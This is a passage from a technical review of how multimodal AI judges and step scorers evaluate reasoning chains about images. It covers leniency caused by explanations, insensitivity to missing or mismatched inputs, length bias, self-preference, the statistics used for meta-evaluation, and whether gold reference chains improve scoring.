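Discriminability d′ = z(correct rejection rate) − z(incorrect rejection rate)

Criterion c = ½ × [z(correct rejection rate) + z(incorrect rejection rate)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a more lenient threshold. Without an explanation, the average rates in the table give d′ = −0.19 − (−0.73) = 0.54 and c = −0.46. With a chain of thought, they give d′ = 0.63 and c = −0.88. The threshold clearly drops, while discrimination barely changes.

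Cai and colleagues calculate the criterion and d′ for each judge, then average across judges. The criterion fell by 0.45 with a chain of thought and by 0.39 with a plain justification, while the small average increases in d′ could be due to chance. A stricter cutoff could therefore undo much of the extra lenience, but it would not make the judges good at this task. Their d′ was low even without explanations, and when they answered the questions themselves, they got only 52.1% right.

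Two controls suggest that the content of the explanation matters. Generic text with no details about the question made the judges slightly stricter. A chain of thought taken from a different question made them much stricter and raised the incorrect rejection rate by 30.7 points. In a third control, Cai and colleagues gave 11 judges blank images under each of four explanation conditions, and discriminability fell in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition. So the judges were using the real images, but explanations still made them more lenient.

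The effect of explanations varies widely by model. Open models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers when an explanation was included, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more. Explanations also raised the ratings of wrong answers more when Cai and colleagues merged the answer and explanation into one response (by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they kept the two separate (by about 0.14). This is relevant to rationales because they usually contain both the reasoning and the answer.

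Marking the image can make the problem worse. In a further test with 12 judges, the correct rejection rate fell from 73.0% to 57.5% with a plain justification, and to 50.3% when the image also had a red box around the object that the wrong answer named. A box that a model draws to support its own answer could mislead a rationale scorer in the same way.

Cai and colleagues tried five instructions on ten judges, and two gave the best protection. Telling the judge to decide conservatively raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to explanations alone, and having it answer the question first raised it by 13%. Even if all 14 judges had improved by 25%, their average would still have been lower than without explanations. The conservative instruction added 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but subtracted 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

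With a correct reference answer, the judge could catch most of these wrong answers without reading the image, but the reference answer wouldn't help it catch chain C, whose answer is right.

### Missing and mismatched inputs

A judge can also give a good score when it has no basis for one. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, have 26 models score responses from 1 to 10, some of them both with and without extended reasoning. They then repeat the test after replacing the image with a black one, deleting the question, or substituting an image or question from another sample. The benchmark has 1,804 samples, some of which test other changes. A reliable judge should lower its score when an input is missing or doesn't fit, and Lee and colleagues measure how far it does so:

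Bias-Deviation = average of (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

An increase counts as 0. A drop from 9 to 7 gives 2/8 = 0.25, and a drop to the minimum score gives 1. The table shows five judges and the average across all models and settings tested.

| Judge | Black image | No question | Neither | Wrong question | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
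| Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, with extended reasoning | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B, a specialized judge | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Nearly every judge penalized a response to the wrong question, which it could detect by comparing the two texts. Far fewer penalized a response about a different image. GPT-5.1 caught every wrong question but took off less than a third of the available marks for a wrong image. A judge that overlooks an unrelated image will probably also overlook a much smaller discrepancy, such as a bar misread by 5.

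The low scores for a missing question are less worrying. A response often makes clear what the question was, so a judge may reasonably find it accurate and informative without seeing the question.

These tests require a score even when no fair one exists, so Lee and colleagues reran three of the judges with the option to decline. The judges declined 6.5% to 26.1% of the samples. On the rest, they penalized missing inputs even less than before (0.18 compared with 0.38 for Qwen3-VL-8B). But this calculation leaves out the declined samples, so a judge gets no credit for correctly declining to score a response about a black image.

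A rationale scorer that fails to penalize a black or unrelated image will miss errors. A reference description should help with unrelated images because it lets the judge compare texts, which these judges do well.

Prompts helped some judges more than others. Lee and colleagues average the results of nine tests, four of which check whether scores stay stable after harmless changes. Prompting the judge to inspect the question, image and response in turn before combining its findings raised this average from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but only from 0.647 to 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. A simpler instruction to check all three inputs lowered LLaVA-Critic's average to 0.600.

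### Length and detail

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, a set of 3,712 pairs of responses. To test for length bias, the benchmark pairs a correct chain with an incorrect one of very different length. The correct chain is shorter in half of these pairs and longer in the other half. A judge that always prefers the longer chain would get every pair in the first half wrong and every pair in the second half right.

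| Judge | Accuracy when the correct chain is short | Accuracy when the correct chain is long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 42.2% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 58.6% |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-4B are about equally accurate on average but have opposite length biases. GPT-5 tends to miss errors in long chains and reject short ones that are sound, while Qwen3-VL-4B does the reverse. The choice of judge could therefore change the result of a comparison between two models that write chains of different lengths.

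A harder test pairs a bare correct answer with a wrong answer that comes with detailed reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer in 23.3% of these pairs, GPT-5 in 9.1% and Qwen3-VL-4B in 3.5%, although guessing would give 50%. None of the models that wrote the chains had solved these questions, so the judges probably couldn't solve many of them either and had only the written reasoning to go on. Length alone can't explain Qwen3-VL-4B's choices, because it usually preferred short chains to long ones but almost never preferred a bare answer to a reasoned one.

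Zou and colleagues also separate length from content. They measure informativeness bias as a judge's accuracy when the more informative answer is better minus its accuracy when the less informative answer is better. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, this gap was 59.0 points for GPT-4o, while the same calculation for longer and shorter answers gave 32.9 points. The informativeness gap was still 44.6 points when they kept only pairs of similar length, so telling a judge to ignore length would leave much of the bias in place.

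The BIRCH method compares both answers with a corrected merger of the two. It reduced GPT-4o's informativeness gap to 44.8 points and its length gap to 20.3. It needs an extra pass through the model, which roughly doubled the running time in a test with a smaller judge.

Zeyu Chen and colleagues address length bias through training. They generate short and long solutions, both correct and incorrect, and pair them so that length doesn't reveal which is right. Training that included these pairs raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on all the length tests combined, including the one with bare answers, from 24.7% to 44.5%. Ordinary preference data alone raised it only to 26.2%. Checking responses against a reference answer would be a simpler fix for these tests, because the two responses in each pair end in different answers.

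### Wrong steps before a right answer

M-JudgeBench also has 738 pairs in which both chains end in the right answer. Zeyu Chen and colleagues built each pair by taking a sound chain for a fairly easy question and using a model to insert one error without changing the answer. The error could be a misread visual detail, a faulty inference, or an incidental mistake such as a wrongly copied symbol. The judge had to prefer the original chain.

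| Judge | Visual error | Faulty inference | Incidental mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.3% | 95.4% | 76.6% |
| R1-Reward, a specialized judge | 79.8% | 79.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% |

The weakness is mostly in the smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro found nearly all the inserted misreadings, which is much better than one might expect from the tests of whole answers.

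But this task is easier than scoring a chain like C. The judge sees the sound chain and the faulty one side by side, so it can compare them. An inserted error may also contradict the rest of the text. If someone changes only the first reading in chain A from 40 to 45, the chain still gives 70 for 2023 and 30 for the rise, although 70 minus 45 is 25. A text-only judge could catch that, whereas the two errors in chain C cancel. A judge that prefers the sound chain might also still accept the faulty one if it saw only that chain.

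Training on ordinary preference data raised Qwen3-VL-8B's detection of these errors from 84.1% to 92.6%. Adding the specially generated pairs in a second stage didn't improve it further (92.1%). A reference answer wouldn't help, since both chains already agree with it, but a reference description could expose the visual errors.

### Preference for a judge's own model family

A judge may also favour text from its own model or related ones. Higher scores for its own answers than for other models' answers don't establish this bias, because its own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of text-only judges, therefore subtracts gold judgments of quality from the scores a judge gives its own answers.

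*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) uses a different correction for multimodal judges. Twelve models each wrote a caption for 4,500 photographs, then scored all the captions with and without human-written reference captions. Koyama and colleagues first put the judges on a common scale, so that a generally strict judge doesn't distort the comparison. For each caption writer, they then calculate how many standard deviations a judge's score lies above or below the average of all 12 judges. This removes most of the advantage a model gets from writing better captions, since all the judges should score those captions higher.

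Every judge scored its own captions above the average judge's score, both with and without references. If no judge had a preference, the chance of all 12 doing so in one setting would be about 1 in 4,000. InternVL2.5-8B had the strongest self-preference, at 3.0 standard deviations. The highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It then gave its own caption a perfect score, while most of the other judges gave it lower scores than they usually give. A judge that was equally lenient toward a description step in a rationale would miss an error.

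References didn't remove self-preference, which fell from 1.08 to 0.55 standard deviations for GPT-4o but rose from 1.84 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The increase could have occurred even if Gemini gave its own captions no more extra points than before. If references made the other judges agree more closely, the same number of extra points would amount to more standard deviations.

Judges also seem to favour models from their own families. Four judges built on Qwen language models gave one another 12 scores, 9 of which were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models in its own line, which had reused parts of its training data or resources. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports similar results for text, where GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, scored its own text lower than expected.

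These results matter for benchmarks such as MME-CoT and VRC-Bench, which use GPT-4o to score reasoning chains, including some that GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o's self-preference was among the lowest in the captioning study, which is mildly reassuring, but captions are much shorter than rationales and contain little reasoning.

Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining the scores of five judges. Relative to the other judges' scores, the extra credit for InternVL2.5-8B's captions fell from 3.03 to 0.34 standard deviations. The extra credit for Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions fell from 1.84 to 0.18, although Gemini wasn't one of the five judges. The combined scores agreed with human ratings slightly more than GPT-4o's scores alone did on one dataset (56.4 against 56.1) and less on another (59.0 against 61.5). The method requires running five models for every caption. It also corrects only preferences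 that differ between judges, so it wouldn't remove the lenience that plausible explanations produce in most of them.

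## Testing scorers against human step labels

Tests on whole answers show the direction of a scorer's bias, but not how often it misjudges a step. To measure that, researchers compare the scorer's verdicts with human labels for the steps of many rationales. They call this meta-evaluation.

The result of testing a scorer against human labels depends partly on the statistic used. Suppose people label ten steps and call eight correct and two wrong. One judge accepts all ten. A second judge rejects one of the wrong steps and one of the correct ones. Both judges agree with people on eight of the ten steps, although only the second finds an error.

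| Statistic | Judge that accepts everything | Judge that rejects one wrong and one correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.38 |
| Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 for correct steps | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| F1 for wrong steps | 0 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

Kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

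Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. The second judge and the people each call 80% of steps correct, so random labelling at those rates would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.38. The statistic S uses the same formula but sets chance agreement to 1 divided by the number of labels, here 1/2, so it gives both judges the same score.

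F1 for wrong steps combines the share of rejected steps that are wrong (precision) with the share of wrong steps that the judge rejects (recall). Macro-F1 averages this score equally with the F1 for correct steps, so a judge can't score well just by accepting nearly every step.

Somers' D is used when a scorer gives scores instead of verdicts. It compares chains in pairs and counts how often the scorer and people put them in the same order. Suppose people call chains A and B correct, and call chain C and a fourth chain, which has larger misreadings, wrong. A scorer gives A, B, C and the fourth chain 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs with one correct and one faulty chain, the scorer orders three as people do and reverses one (B and C), so matches exceed reversals by 2.

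The statistic has two versions. The first divides by the four pairs with different human labels, which gives 2/4 = 0.50. The second divides by the pairs with different scores, here all six, which gives 2/6 = 0.33. In the second version, a scorer that scored both correct chains above the others would reach only 4/6 = 0.67, unless it gave some chains equal scores.

### MiCEval's labelled chains

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 chains from four models, ranging from GPT-4o to the much weaker InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, on questions from eight datasets. Four of the authors labelled the chains, and each chain received three labels. After dropping those without a clear majority, they had 903 chains with 2,889 steps in total.

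Their agreement was 0.888 on the harder half of the questions and 0.795 on the easier half. These figures are S, not kappa, so they may be inflated when one label is very common. On the easier half, people judged 87% of description steps fully correct. Two annotators who each marked a random 87% of steps correct would agree 77% of the time and reach an S of 0.55, although their kappa would be 0. The published figures are well above 0.55, but they don't show how often annotators agreed about the faulty steps.

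The main test uses Somers' D to compare chain scores with the human verdict on the whole chain. All the judges are from 2024 and have since been superseded.

| Judge | One score for the whole chain | One score per step, no rubric | One score per step, with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.284 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 0.130 | 0.169 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.176 | 0.075 | 0.194 |
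| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.129 |

The best earlier metric, LLM-Score, reached 0.162. GPT-4o with the rubric did best, but most of its gain over a single score came from judging the steps separately. On the harder questions, GPT-4o did slightly better without the rubric (0.282 against 0.272). The rubric helped MiniCPM-V far more than it helped GPT-4o.

Most scorers probably can't reach 1 on this scale, so 0.284 is not as low as it looks. The published figures fit the second version of Somers' D, which divides by the number of pairs with different scores. Under that version, CLIP's D of 0.060 implies a Spearman rank correlation of 0.104, close to the published 0.105. The first version implies 0.052. People judged 492 of the 903 chains fully correct, so only about half of all pairs contain one correct and one faulty chain. Under the second version, a scorer that never gave two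 chains the same score could therefore reach at most about 0.50.

This version also favours scorers that give many equal scores. Zhou and colleagues found that 90.4% of fully correct chains and 42.8% of faulty ones end in the right answer. A scorer that gave 1 to every chain with the right answer and 0 to the rest would therefore have a D of about 0.55, nearly twice GPT-4o's. The first version is fairer, giving this answer check 0.48 and GPT-4o at most 0.57. GPT-4o's result is more respectable because it had to judge without knowing the answer, but we may learn little more about a chain from its scores than from checking the final answer.

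In a separate test, the judges labelled individual steps. On the harder questions, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.46 for wrong reasoning steps and only 0.14 for wrong description steps. Its labels matched people's on 63% of description steps, but calling every one fully correct would have matched about 76%. None of the seven models tested reached that level. The low F1 may partly come from confusing the two labels for a faulty description, "partially correct" and "unsupported". Even so, judges of that generation were clearly poor at finding steps that misdescribed the image.

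### Finding every wrong step in VisualProcessBench

VisualProcessBench is much larger, with 2,866 solutions and 26,950 steps. Weiyun Wang and colleagues took the questions from five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, and the solutions from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QVQ-72B. People labelled 16,585 steps correct, 7,691 incorrect and 2,674 neutral.

Earlier text-only benchmarks asked a scorer only for the first error. That works badly for models that notice a mistake and correct it, because the later steps may be sound again. VisualProcessBench therefore asks for every wrong step and reports macro-F1. These are some of the results from 2025:

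| Scorer | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 |
| VisualPRM (8 billion parameters, trained to score steps) | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 |

Small models without special training scored close to chance. Some scored below it because they accepted almost everything, and a judge that accepts every step scores only 41. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 for correct steps and 19.2 for wrong ones. Since 32% of the scored steps are wrong, these figures imply that it rejected about 13% of steps whether they were correct or wrong.

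VisualPRM did better than every untrained open model, including some about nine times its size, and was level with Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also has the advantage that its developers can set how high its probability must be for a step to count as correct. A prompted judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" has no such setting, so a tendency to accept incorrect steps directly lowers its score.

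In 2026 Junxin Wang and colleagues reported a score of 67.5 for their method of checking visual premises, 5.5 points above VisualPRM. A scorer that misjudged 36% of correct steps and 36% of wrong ones would score about 62, and one that misjudged about 30% of each would score 67.5. Even the better method is therefore far from reliable at checking steps.

Other work from 2026 aims to train scorers on less data rather than to raise their scores. Li and colleagues report that a scorer trained on their selected tenth of the data beat one trained on a random tenth by 4.1% in relative terms, or about 2.5 points if scores are near 60. Differences of this size should be interpreted cautiously. In an earlier comparison of training sets, they used the version of each scorer that did best on VisualProcessBench itself during training, which can make scores look slightly better than they would on new solutions.

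Agreement with step labels seems to predict whether a scorer is useful. Wang and colleagues had several scorers choose the best of eight solutions by InternVL2.5-8B. The chosen solution had the right answer 33.0% of the time with random choice, 33.2% with InternVL2.5-8B as the judge, 34.2% with InternVL2.5-78B, and 41.1% with VisualPRM.

How a scorer combines its step scores also matters, but step labels don't test this. When VisualPRM ranked solutions by their highest step score instead of the average, accuracy fell to 35.9%, even though its judgments of individual steps, and therefore its macro-F1, did not change.

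### How labelling rules favour some scorers

MiCEval and VisualProcessBench can label the same step differently. The table shows the labels their rules give to chain C, which misreads two bars, and to the sound chain B with its conclusion repeated.

| Step | VisualProcessBench | MiCEval |
|---|---|---|
| Chain C: sales in 2021 were 45 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Chain C: sales in 2023 were 75 | Wrong | Wrong |
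| Chain C: the rise is 30 | Correct | Wrong, because it builds on errors |
| Chain B with an extra step: so sales rose by 30 in total | Neutral and not scored | Uninformative, so the whole chain fails |

Suppose two judges both understand chain C, but one rejects only the two misreadings and the other rejects all three steps. On VisualProcessBench, the first judge gets a perfect result and the second makes a false rejection. On MiCEval, the second judge gets a perfect result and the first misses an error.

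The entry for "the rise is 30" under VisualProcessBench is based on how its examples are labeled, not on a written rule. In one example, the question asks for the largest sum of two two-digit numbers made from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The solution chooses 54 and 32 and adds them to get 86, although 52 + 43 = 95 is larger. The annotators marked the choice of numbers wrong, the addition correct and the final answer wrong.

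This practice can penalize scorers like VisualPRM, whose training labels come from continuations. After "54 + 32 = 86", a model can reach 95 only by going back and choosing other numbers, so most continuations will fail and the addition may well get a negative label. A scorer that learned this pattern would reject a step the human annotators accepted.

VisualProcessBench and MiCEval treat padding differently, which favours different scorers. VisualProcessBench excludes neutral steps, about 10% of the total, from its calculation, so a judge's handling of repetition doesn't affect its result. In MiCEval, repetition is the most common fault in chains with a right answer (10.6%), ahead of misdescribed attributes (8.7%). MiCEval's rubric covers repetition and relevance, as the labels do, while CLIP only measures how well text fits an image. Some of the rubric's lead over CLIP may come from using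 the same definition of a good chain as the annotators.

MiCEval's filter also makes the test easier. If annotators split two to one on a step's type, only two sets of quality labels remain for that step, and any disagreement between them removes the whole chain. The filter also removes a chain if annotators split on the type of at least half its steps. Steps that mix description and reasoning, such as chain B's "2022 exceeded 2021 by 15", are the most likely to cause these splits. Only 81 of the 2,889 remaining steps count as both, so the results are weak evidence of how scorers handle such steps.

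In both datasets, the annotators could see the right answer, which may have made them less careful when a solution ended correctly. If an annotator marked the two misreadings in chain C as correct, a scorer that flagged them would appear to make two false rejections, while one that accepted the whole chain would appear to make no errors. This could favor continuation-based scorers, because their training labels also depend on reaching the right answer.

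Nobody has measured how often this happens, but annotators sometimes found faulty steps in solutions with right answers. In one geometry solution from VisualProcessBench, a step gives an angle as 50°, but the final answer is 20°, which is right. The annotator marked that step wrong and the final answer correct.

The VisualProcessBench labels also contain some clear mistakes. One question asks for the range of eight sales figures, the lowest 81 and the highest 97. The solution defines the range as the maximum minus the minimum and gets 16. Apart from a neutral opening line, every step is labelled "incorrect", even the definition. Thirteen people did all the labelling in three days, about 690 steps per person per day. The researchers reviewed about 10% of the solutions and sent back batches with errors, but they report no agreement rate between annotators. It is therefore unclear what score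 a perfect scorer could get.

### CRYSTAL's check of its matches

Barrios and Jin used human labels to test whether the matcher in CRYSTAL's reference-based scorer pairs steps that mean the same thing, not whether the steps are true. They took 100 pairs, each with one step from a gold chain and one from GPT-5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Llama 3.2-11B. One annotator, who couldn't see the matcher's decisions, marked each pair as equivalent or not.

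| Similarity of the pair | Matcher's decision | Pairs | Annotator disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | No match | 33 | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | No match | 14 | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | Match | 19 | 6 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Match | 25 | 9 |
| 0.70 or more | Match | 9 | 1 |

Overall agreement was 84%. The published kappa is 0.534, but the counts in the table give 0.685, so the published value seems to be wrong or to come from a different calculation. Only one person annotated the pairs, so how often two people would agree on such pairs is unknown.

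The direction of the disagreements matters more than either figure, because in all 16 the matcher accepted a match that the annotator rejected. These were 30% of the 53 matches it accepted. Every false match raises both precision and recall. If 30% of GPT-5's matches on CRYSTAL were false, removing them would lower its precision from 0.925 to about 0.65 and its recall from 0.479 to about 0.33.

That is only a rough estimate, because Barrios and Jin deliberately included many borderline pairs. They argue that agreement in normal use should therefore be higher than 84%. It probably is, but mainly because most possible pairs of steps in a real evaluation are unrelated, and the matcher rejects those easily. These rejections don't affect precision, which depends only on the pairs the matcher accepts.

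The annotator refused 6 of the 19 accepted pairs in the borderline group (similarities from 0.20 to 0.50) and 10 of the 34 above it, or 32% and 29%. If all of GPT-5's matches fell between 0.50 and 0.70, its corrected precision would be about 0.59. If all were at 0.70 or more, it would be about 0.82, though that band has only nine pairs. The published precision is too high under either assumption.

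False matches don't necessarily change the ranking of the models. If every model had the same share of them, removing them would lower all the F1 scores by the same proportion. The published results don't give the share for each model, so a model that writes vague steps, which resemble many gold steps, could be gaining more from false matches than the others.

The annotator found no missed paraphrases among the 47 pairs below the threshold. Only 14 of those pairs were close to the threshold, however, and finding none in 14 is compatible with a true rate of missed paraphrases in that range of up to about 19%.

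### Testing both kinds of scorer on the same chains

None of these three datasets compares reference-based and reference-free scorers on the same labelled chains. MiCEval and VisualProcessBench have human labels for each step but test only reference-free scorers. CRYSTAL has reference chains but no human labels for whether a model's steps are correct. Comparing the macro-F1 of 62 on VisualProcessBench with the 84% agreement on CRYSTAL therefore doesn't show which approach makes fewer mistakes.

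Existing data may allow a comparison. VisualProcessBench includes 712 labelled solutions to questions from MathVision, a collection of 3,040 competition problems. CRYSTAL has gold chains for 3,039 MathVision questions, so nearly all of the 712 solutions should already have a gold chain. A researcher could run CRYSTAL's matcher on them and count the correct steps without a match (false rejections) and the wrong steps with a match (missed errors). VisualPRM's macro-F1 on the same solutions is 62.1.

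In this comparison, the researcher should separately count correct steps that go unmatched only because the solution splits its reasoning into smaller steps than the gold chain does. Step labels can't test recall, because an omitted step has no label.

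## What changes when the same judge is given a reference

Measuring how much a reference contributes requires the same judge to score the same chains with and without a gold chain, and people to label the steps so that researchers can count both kinds of mistake. Running CRYSTAL's matcher and VisualPRM on the same labelled solutions wouldn't show how much the reference contributes, because the scorer would change too. None of the studies below meets all these requirements with images. Some grade only answers, some change the judge along with the reference, and some have no condition without a reference.

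### The case for references and the reply

*LlamaV-o1* calls for references so that a chain with a small but damaging error, like the misreadings in chain C, doesn't get a high score. Its benchmark, VRC-Bench, adds a gold chain to measures adapted from ROSCOE, but it also replaces ROSCOE's much smaller language models with GPT-4o. If its scores are better, the reason may be the change of model rather than the gold chain.

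Jiang and colleagues argue that a judge can't fairly grade questions it can't solve. They also object that judges with only the final answer as a reference check whether each step is valid but not whether it helps answer the question. A chain could list ten true facts about a chart, guess the answer and still score well. A rubric that rates relevance, as MiCEval's does, largely solves this second problem, but it doesn't fix a judge's inability to read the chart.

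*SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) replies that gold chains take a lot of work to write and may not be unique. A reference-based score therefore depends on which chains people happened to write and how many.

Reference chains take the most work to write for hard questions. For *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected 600 visual puzzles from China's civil service examination and found that the models of the time couldn't draft a correct chain. Three annotators therefore worked on each chain independently and discussed any differences. Annotators who couldn't solve a puzzle received the answer as a hint. Correcting a model's draft therefore saves people the least time on hard questions, which are also the ones where a judge most needs a reference.

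### Grading the same answers twice

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, come closest to changing only the reference, though their judges grade answers to text questions, not steps. They deliberately chose two imperfect judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to mark answers from 19 models to Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. The judges rated each answer correct, partly correct or incorrect, first without the reference solution and then with it.

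A single judge's ranking of the models without the reference had a Spearman correlation of 0.725 with the ranking based on the reference. To see what this means, let d be the number of places a model moves between the two rankings and n the number of models:

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

With 19 models, a correlation of 0.725 implies that the squared difference between a model's ranks with and without the reference averages 16.5, so a typical model moves about four places. Averaging the judges' scores raised the correlation to 0.767, and a statistical model that allows for unknown judge quality raised it to 0.791. The 95% intervals calculated in the usual way, by resampling the questions, included the with-reference rank for only 37% of the models.

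Vossler and colleagues treat the scores given with the reference as the truth, but the same judges produced both sets of scores. If a judge overlooks a mistake both times, its two scores agree and the mistake stays hidden. The correlation therefore measures how much the reference changed the ranking. It doesn't show how accurate either ranking was, or whether the judges were too lenient or too strict without the reference.

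On two sets of multiple-choice questions, where an answer key supplied the truth, a single judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.869 and 0.855 with the true one. Judges without a reference can evidently rank models fairly well. One reason is that a ranking can be right even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of sound chains and a share b of faulty ones, and a model's chains are sound in a share p of cases:

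Share accepted = pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

Suppose the judge accepts a share a of sound chains and a smaller share b of faulty ones, and both shares are the same for every model. A model with more sound chains then always has more chains accepted. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, a model with 80% sound chains has 84% accepted, and one with 60% has 78%. The judge ranks the two models correctly even though it accepts 60% of faulty chains. Vossler and colleagues prove that this holds for verdicts with two levels. With three or more levels, different patterns of judge error can produce the same scores but imply different rankings, so researchers also need some prior knowledge of how the judge errs.

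The result depends on the judge treating all models alike. Suppose the second model misreads charts in the same way as the judge, so the judge accepts 90% of that model's faulty chains instead of 60%. The judge then accepts 90% of all that model's chains, and the weaker model comes out ahead. This is a serious possibility for questions about images, because a model and a judge may share misreadings. A reference with the correct bar heights would help, and it matters even more for a verdict on a single chain, where the judge's errors can't cancel out.

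### A reference compared with a better judge

He and colleagues tested scorers on text chains written by versions of GPT-3. Experts had rated the chains for overall quality. The main judge was GPT-4, now long superseded. The table gives Somers' D for the two datasets with human-written explanations, using 200 chains from GSM8K and 151 from e-SNLI. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and e-SNLI contains problems about whether one statement supports another.

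| Scorer | What it compares the chain with | GSM8K | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE | No reference | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| ROSCOE | Human-written chain | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | No reference | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4, told to analyse the chain first | No reference | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, told to answer the question first | Its own response | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| SocREval, which combines these prompts | Its own response | 0.82 | 0.58 |

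A perfect scorer could reach 1 on this version of Somers' D, so the figures aren't comparable with those from MiCEval.

He and colleagues report that SocREval outperforms both reference-free and reference-based measures. Compared with measures that use human references, it clearly wins on one dataset and effectively ties on GSM8K, where it leads by 0.01 and averaged 0.80 across six wordings of the prompt. The other two datasets in the study, DROP and Cosmos QA, have no human explanations, so they don't allow a comparison with references.

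The two ROSCOE rows show more about the effect of a reference. Adding a human-written chain raised the best score from 0.32 to 0.81 on GSM8K and from 0.30 to 0.43 on e-SNLI. ROSCOE is a collection of measures, and each row shows whichever did best on that dataset, so the scores with and without a reference don't come from quite the same scorer. But with a reference, ROSCOE's small models clearly beat simply prompted GPT-4 on both datasets. GPT-4 needed a more careful prompt to catch up, which roughly doubled its cost.

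Much of the improvement on GSM8K may come from knowing the right answer. People usually gave higher marks to chains with right answers than to those with wrong ones. GPT-4 overrated the chains with wrong answers when given the simple prompt, and did so less with SocREval. If a reference shows that the answer is wrong, a scorer can correct these missed errors without examining any steps, but it can't correct the ones in chain C this way. He et al. don't report rates of missed errors or false rejections, so the size of each change is unknown.

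Telling GPT-4 to answer first gives it its own answer as a reference. This helped much more on arithmetic than on e-SNLI. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) studies judges that compare text answers with their own. It reports that their performance depends mainly on their own knowledge, and that they do best on questions they can answer correctly. A judge that is confident in a wrong answer marks down correct ones. The paper therefore recommends the method mainly for judges that are accurate in the subject.

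These results support the claim by Jiang and colleagues about questions a judge can't solve, at least when the judge relies on its own solution. For the bar chart, a judge that misreads the values as 45 and 75 would repeat the error by writing chain C as its reference. It would then reject the first two steps of chain A and accept all of C. Zou and colleagues found a similar problem with images when judges left a true detail out of their own answers. A checked reference can correct a judge's misreading.

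### High scores despite a human reference

Bi and colleagues tested whether judges use a good reference well. They picked 40 of the 600 VERIFY puzzles at random and compared the explanations by OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, with the human chains. o1 had answered only 6 of the 40 (15%) correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Three text-only judges scored how well two chains aligned, on a scale up to 10. The researchers also had a language model expand each human chain into three stages: recognizing the useful visual features, finding the pattern, and deducing the missing figure.

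The table gives the scores when the judges saw the reasoning without the option o1 had chosen.

| Judge | o1's chain and the human chain | o1's chain and the expanded human chain | Human chain and its own expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 6.35 | 6.80 | 8.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6.60 | 8.10 | 8.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.20 | 8.35 | 9.85 |

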